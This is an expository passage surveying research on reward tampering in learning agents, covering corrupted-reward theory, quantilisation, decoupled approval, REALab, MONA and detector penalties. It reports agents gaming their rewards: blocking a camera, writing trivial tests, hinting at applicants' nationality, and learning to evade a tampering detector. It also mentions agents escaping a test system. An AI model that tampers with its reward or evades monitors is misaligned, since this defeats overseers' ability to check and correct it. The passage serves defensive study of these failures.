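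In the comments, Armstrong objected to relying on a faulty observation and thought a supervisor who acts against their own preferences would make a better example. Everitt replied that images designed to fool neural networks make such errors plausible, and that drugs or propaganda could affect the supervisor in much the same way. The example also uses the word "wireheading" more broadly than usual. Everitt's definition covers any agent in a state where its observed reward differs from the true one, so it includes this agent, which neither causes the error nor knows about it.

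*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that no agent can solve this problem without some assumption about which evidence is reliable. In one example, a robot gets full reward in the shower because water short-circuits its sensor. Any world has a mirror world where the true reward in each state is 1 minus the original, but different sensor errors produce exactly the same readings. However much the robot explores, it can't tell which of the two worlds it is in, or whether the false reward is the one for standing in the shower or the one for baking cakes. If it earns 80 of a possible 100 points of true reward in one world, it earns 20 in the other.

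An agent's failure can be measured by its *regret*, the true reward it misses compared with the best policy for its world. If the observed reward can contain any pattern of errors, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. A designer can avoid this result by guaranteeing that the observed reward is correct in some states, such as those where a robot is back in the laboratory.

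### From ideal agents to trained ones

Most of these proposals specify how an agent scores its plans. They apply most naturally to a system with a separate world model and planner, because the designer can choose what the planner maximises. Everitt and colleagues expect that such a system's beliefs could be the internal state of a neural network, though the reward function would still have to interpret those beliefs. They left turning the designs into practical algorithms for later work.

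A network trained by gradient descent may have no such planner and, as Turner argued, need not pursue the reward it was trained on. Everitt and colleagues analyse only whether the objective is a good one. Value reinforcement learning also needs C, the agent's credences about its goal, and a language model has no built-in counterpart to C. One could ask the model for these probabilities, but its answers might have little to do with how it chooses its actions.

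Results about optimal policies may not hold for trained agents either. In one of Metoyer's settings, agents that farmed the key earned an average return of −0.94 across 200 board layouts, although every layout had a route to the goal worth at least 0.97. A proof that the optimal policy doesn't tamper would help just as little if training stopped at a different policy.

Training creates a further difficulty, because a forged reward that reaches the update rule strengthens whatever the model did to forge it, even if the designer meant the reward only as evidence. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* recommends keeping the reward signal out of the agent's control. For present language models, this is a more direct remedy than a new utility function, because it doesn't depend on which goals the model has learned.

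## Defences that change the feedback and the training

Preventing an agent from tampering with its reward signal helps only if the signal is accurate to begin with, and the agent can't check this from the signal alone. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel", the source of the earlier example of the robot in the shower, proves a theorem about this difficulty that limits every defence based on better feedback or training.

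### What a reward can't reveal about itself

Everitt and colleagues model the problem as a *corrupt reward Markov decision process*. It adds one component to the standard decision process, a corruption function C that turns the intended reward in each state, Ṙ(s), into the reward the agent observes there:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

C_s might leave the reward unchanged in most rooms of the house, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the intended reward is. The model covers tampering, faulty sensors and badly chosen rewards, since all of them make the observed reward differ from the intended one.

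By the theorem already mentioned, no policy is sure to do well if the observed reward can contain any pattern of errors. A uniform prior doesn't get around this. Suppose that rewards are either 0 or 1 and that the robot considers four corruption rules equally likely in each room: leave the reward alone, reverse it, always show 0 or always show 1. Whether the intended reward is 0 or 1, two of the four rules would show a 1, so a reading of 1 leaves the robot exactly as unsure about the intended reward as before.

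More exploration doesn't help either, because each room's readings concern only that room, so nothing the robot observes elsewhere can contradict the shower.

Even strong restrictions on how rewards can be corrupted may not be enough. Suppose designers guarantee that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues prove that in some sets of possible worlds, the worst-case regret of Bayesian agents still approaches 1 − 1/|S| per step, where |S| is the number of states. With a hundred states, this means losing 0.99 of a possible reward of 1 per step in the worst case. The result holds even for an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence, as in value reinforcement learning. Once it has visited every state, it settles in one whose observed reward it most associates with a high intended reward,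 and that state may be corrupt.

### Learning about one room from another

The first defence is *decoupled feedback*, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward in another. The corruption then depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is learning about. The shower may distort everything the robot learns while standing in it, but not what the owner tells the robot in the kitchen.

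Suppose the robot knows that at most one room distorts its feedback. The feedback it gets in the hall and in the kitchen gives being in the shower a value of 0, but the feedback it gets in the shower gives a value of 1. The hall and the kitchen can't both be distorting the feedback, so the true value is 0. An ordinary learner would have only the reading from the shower. If the robot could get readings in only two rooms and they differed, it couldn't tell which one was distorted.

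If at most q states are corrupt, the agent needs to be able to observe each state's reward either from a state it knows to be safe or from more than 2q states, so that most of the observations are always correct. Everitt and colleagues prove that when this condition holds, an agent that can travel between all the states and maximises expected intended reward has a regret per step that falls to zero.

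Some kinds of feedback meet this condition more easily than others. A person can carefully evaluate any situation while the robot is back in the laboratory. Stories can describe almost any state, and the robot can hear them in many places. Watching a supervisor act is less reliable, because the supervisor's choices mostly reveal the value of states a few steps away. None of these sources helps with an error that is the same everywhere. If the owner is wrong about what the shower is worth, the robot will receive the same wrong value in every room.

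Decoupled feedback lets an agent learn about a state without entering it, so the robot can learn that the shower is worthless without going in. It also gives the robot a reason to gather evidence in several places before trusting any of them.

### Settling for good enough

Where feedback can't be decoupled, the agent can protect itself by choosing at random among states with high observed reward instead of seeking the highest. Jessica Taylor proposed this approach, called *quantilisation*. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

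This works if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Everitt and colleagues assume that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states have an intended reward above δ. Take 100 states, of which at most one is corrupt, and set δ to 0.9. At least 10 states are then truly worth more than 0.9. The corrupt state may show a false reward of 1 and join them, but the agent will pick it no more than about one time in ten. Its average intended reward is therefore at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and its regret at most 0.19. With the best choice of δ, which is 1 − √(q/|S|), the general bound on regret per step is

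1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. An agent that always went to the state with the highest reading could have a regret close to 1 under the same conditions.

Choosing actions at random doesn't offer the same protection. Suppose one action leads to an honest state and 99 others lead to a corrupt one. An agent that picks an action at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, whereas a quantiliser picks at random between the two states and so reaches the honest one half the time.

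Everitt and colleagues tested the method on a board of 25 tiles. Several goal tiles had an intended reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. The table gives averages over 100 runs of a million steps each:

| Agent | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Q-learning with softmax, which favours better-looking actions without always taking the best | 0.657 | 0.111 |
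| Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantiliser's results vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39. It chooses only once, so in an unlucky run it goes to the corrupt tile and stays there. Its average performance is therefore a poor guarantee for someone who will build only one robot. The method also depends on how many ways there are to get a false reward. If a robot can forge its reward in a thousand ways, the corrupt states it can choose from may outnumber the uncorrupted ones.

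Quantilisation requires the agent to visit every state at first, with all the dangers that involves. Once it has chosen a state, it stops exploring permanently.

### Rating an action the agent didn't take

Decoupling can also work within a single state. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, replace rewards with *approval*, a supervisor's rating of how good an action would be, taking its later consequences into account. Each step of training then goes as follows:

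1. The program draws two actions from the policy, independently of each other. The agent will take one of them, and the supervisor will rate the other, called the *query*.
2. The agent takes its action, which may corrupt the channel that carries the rating.
3. The rating of the query arrives through that channel.
4. The program makes the query more or less likely according to the rating, and leaves the action taken out of the update.

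Suppose the household robot's owner rates vacuuming at 1 and leaning on the device that transmits ratings at 0. Leaning adds 10 to whatever rating is being transmitted. The robot currently chooses each action half the time.

| Rated action | Owner's rating | Rating received if it is also the action taken | Average rating received if the program draws the two separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuuming | 1 | 1 | 6 |
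| Leaning on the device | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the ordinary arrangement, leaning is rated 10 and vacuuming 1. With separate draws, the robot leans on the device half of the time, whichever action the owner is rating. Leaning still corrupts the feedback, but it now adds 5 on average to both ratings, so vacuuming averages 6 and leaning 5.

The proof for policy gradients generalises this. Let k be the query, d the supervisor's rating of it, c the corruption, and g(k) the change in the policy's settings that makes k more likely. The average update is

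E[(d + c) g(k)] = E[d g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)]

The last term splits into two factors because the query and the action taken are independent. The second factor is zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so raising some lowers others. That leaves the update the agent would have received from honest ratings. Individual updates can still be far off, so a large corruption may slow learning.

The proof assumes that the corruption adds the same amount to every rating. If it instead replaced every rating with the same number, the agent would learn nothing. A *self-aggrandizing* action, which raises only its own ratings, is worse. Suppose the robot could lean on the device in a way that added 10 only to ratings of leaning. If it leans with probability p, the average rating of leaning is 10p, while vacuuming still gets 1, so training favours leaning when p is above 0.1 and vacuuming when p is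 below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues therefore suspect that decoupling may protect agents in many cases where the assumption fails, as long as such actions stay rare, but they leave the proof to later work.

The supervisor also has to rate actions without seeing what they lead to. In exchange, the agent learns about actions it doesn't take. In a version based on Q-learning, the queries keep a minimum rate of randomness even after the agent has almost stopped acting at random. The policy-gradient version has no such minimum, and its queries become less varied as its behaviour does.

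### Rewards made of blocks

Most simulators can't test these defences, because they deliver the reward through a channel that the agent can't touch. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulator without such a channel. Feedback has to pass through *registers*, such as a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent can push or throw the blocks like any other object, and depending on which one it moves, it falsifies either the next reading alone or every reading from then on.

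In the main test, the agent collected small apples worth 1 each and a large apple worth 10, which lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Taking the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever off by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
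|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary learning with a secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from using approval, even when the supervisor rates the action the agent takes. An approval agent looks only one step ahead, because the rating already covers the consequences. It tampered when it came across a register on its way to the apples, but didn't seek one out. Decoupling then removed much of the remaining tampering. For the policy-gradient agents, decoupling made no clear difference to the return, since the two returns, 13.4 and 13.7, differ by less than the variation between training runs.

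These agents' ratings came from a network that had already learned the task with a secure reward channel, so the experiment shows how decoupling works when approval is nearly perfect. The researchers trained the approval agents for roughly 100 million steps, far more than a person could rate.

### Approval in place of later reward

The approval agents' indifference to distant registers is the basis of *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, aim it at tampering that takes several steps, such as moving a chair today in order to reach the scale tomorrow. An ordinary learner gives an early action credit for all the reward that follows. A MONA agent picks the action a that maximises

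r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. Moving the chair then pays only if the overseer thinks it a good idea. In the language of causal influence diagrams, the agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward. It still has one to mislead the overseer about its present action.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole in one corner. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1, and each step costs 0.01. The agent is meant to deliver just one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But if the agent first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can deliver both. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, which cost at most 0.5, so delivering two boxes earns at least 1.5 and delivering one earns less than 1. An ordinary learner that looks far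 enough ahead will therefore block the camera.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in data released by Farquhar and colleagues, agents trained in the ordinary way blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases. MONA agents never did this, and they delivered a single box as intended in 99.9% of cases.

The MONA agents might have behaved well only because they never discovered that they could block the camera. To check, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked it. With MONA, the agent unlearned the habit and reached the intended behaviour in about as many steps as when it trained from scratch. So the method doesn't depend on keeping the agent from discovering tampering.

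### The performance given up

A MONA agent can only be as far-sighted as its overseer. If the overseer's estimates equal the future reward under the best possible policy, the agent finds that policy. If they equal the future reward under an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert and may do better, but only by improving on the expert one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would have been unlikely to approve it.

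MONA therefore narrows exploration. The agent may try a strange plan during training, but it won't learn to repeat the plan unless the overseer can see why each step is useful. This excludes both harmful and excellent plans that people don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend accepting this limit for present systems, where they would improve monitoring first.

A defence sometimes lowers an agent's measured performance only because it stops the agent from tampering. In one MONA experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program that earned reward for passing them. The model with ordinary training learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on tests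 the researchers had held back.

A second experiment measured how much reward MONA gives up. A model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while finances did so only 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model averaged about 0.4. The ordinary learner scored higher by giving its summaries a warmer or colder tone depending on nationality.

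The overseer also has to base approval on what it expects to happen, not on what does happen. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on decisions that a separate, fixed model made from the summaries, the MONA model learned to hint at nationality as well. MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes a single step, such as writing a program that just prints the expected answers.

Replacing an ideal overseer with a learned one is harder. Heath trained simple classifiers to supply the approval on the camera board. The best run never blocked the camera, but it delivered a single box in only 11.9% of cases. Heath used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to tamper, so this run doesn't show that learned approval is safe.

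### Ceilings, charges and isolation

Capping the reward is simpler than any of these methods. Metoyer notes that researchers have proposed bounded objectives because they weaken the incentive for extreme actions. But Metoyer's agents tampered with a capped reward and failed at their task. A cap can also narrow exploration once the agent reaches it, though this matters less if tampering can affect only a small part of the total reward and the rest comes from the task.

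Penalising tampering narrows exploration more usefully, by discouraging one known action, and Metoyer's agents learned the task when the penalty was high enough. However, the program could always detect when an agent had pressed the reset. A designer who can identify tampering that reliably can often remove the opportunity for it instead.

Another defence is to isolate the grader, for example by running the tests on a computer that the agent can't reach. The bottom row of the REALab results shows roughly what perfect isolation would achieve. The agent in that row, which had a secure reward channel, had the highest return in the table. It tampered in 6% of episodes, but probably by accident, since tampering earned it nothing. Isolation doesn't steer the agent away from particular plans, so the agent can explore the task as widely as before. The agent also still has a reason to explore, because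 it can't forge the reward but can raise it by finding a better way to do the job. However, if the designers isolate the grader by taking away tools or network access, they also narrow what the agent can try.

No current method guarantees isolation. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test system in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated. An assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction can't be fully isolated from its grader, because the user is part of the grader and the assistant has to be able to talk to the user. Kumar and colleagues expect feedback that agents can influence to become the norm in important applications. Isolation also doesn't fix a bad reward function or an inaccurate grader. Africa and Ting's models still inflated their grades on summaries when the grades had no effect on their reward.

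### Training against a detector

If designers can't prevent tampering, they can try to detect and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering in REALab, then used it to reduce the agent's reward and to end any episode when it put the probability of tampering above 50%. On an agent that hadn't trained against it, the network detected every episode with tampering. An agent that had trained against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than an agent with no detector, and in 46% of episodes it did so undetected. When the reward channel was secure, tampering gained the agent nothing and happened only by accident, and the same penalty reduced it from 6% to 2%.

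*hacktrace* (2026) examined how large a penalty needs to be by penalising a language model whenever a detector judged that it had cheated on a programming problem. If a pass is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.5, a detected cheat still earns 0.5, more than an honest failure. With that penalty, 81% of attempts were cheats after 120 training steps. With a penalty of 10 and the best version of the detector, 1.5% of attempts on new problems were cheats and 30.8% were honest passes.

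*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Small or infrequent penalties had no effect, and the model learned to cheat without first learning to avoid detection. Larger penalties worked better, but the paper warns that once they dominate the reward, the model may mainly learn to evade the monitor. A more general argument, published in December 2026, is that penalties from an imperfect monitor can reward going undetected.

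A learner can hide a cheat even when it isn't punished for showing it. In the loan experiment, the ordinary learner hinted at nationality when a monitor penalised any mention of it, but it also hinted when Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake and so rewarded those mentions. They think that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, and that this shaped what it explored.

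Penalties make an agent explore less around whatever the detector flags, including honest behaviour flagged by mistake. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more cheating and also punishes more good but unusual solutions. A penalty also gives the agent more reason to look for tampering that the detector misses.

Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release an agent. If the detector isn't used in training, the agent gets no reward for evading it, and exploration is unaffected. But the designers must keep it out of training even after an agent fails the check. If they adjust the training and try again until an agent passes, they select for agents that the detector doesn't catch, though much more slowly than a penalty at every step would.
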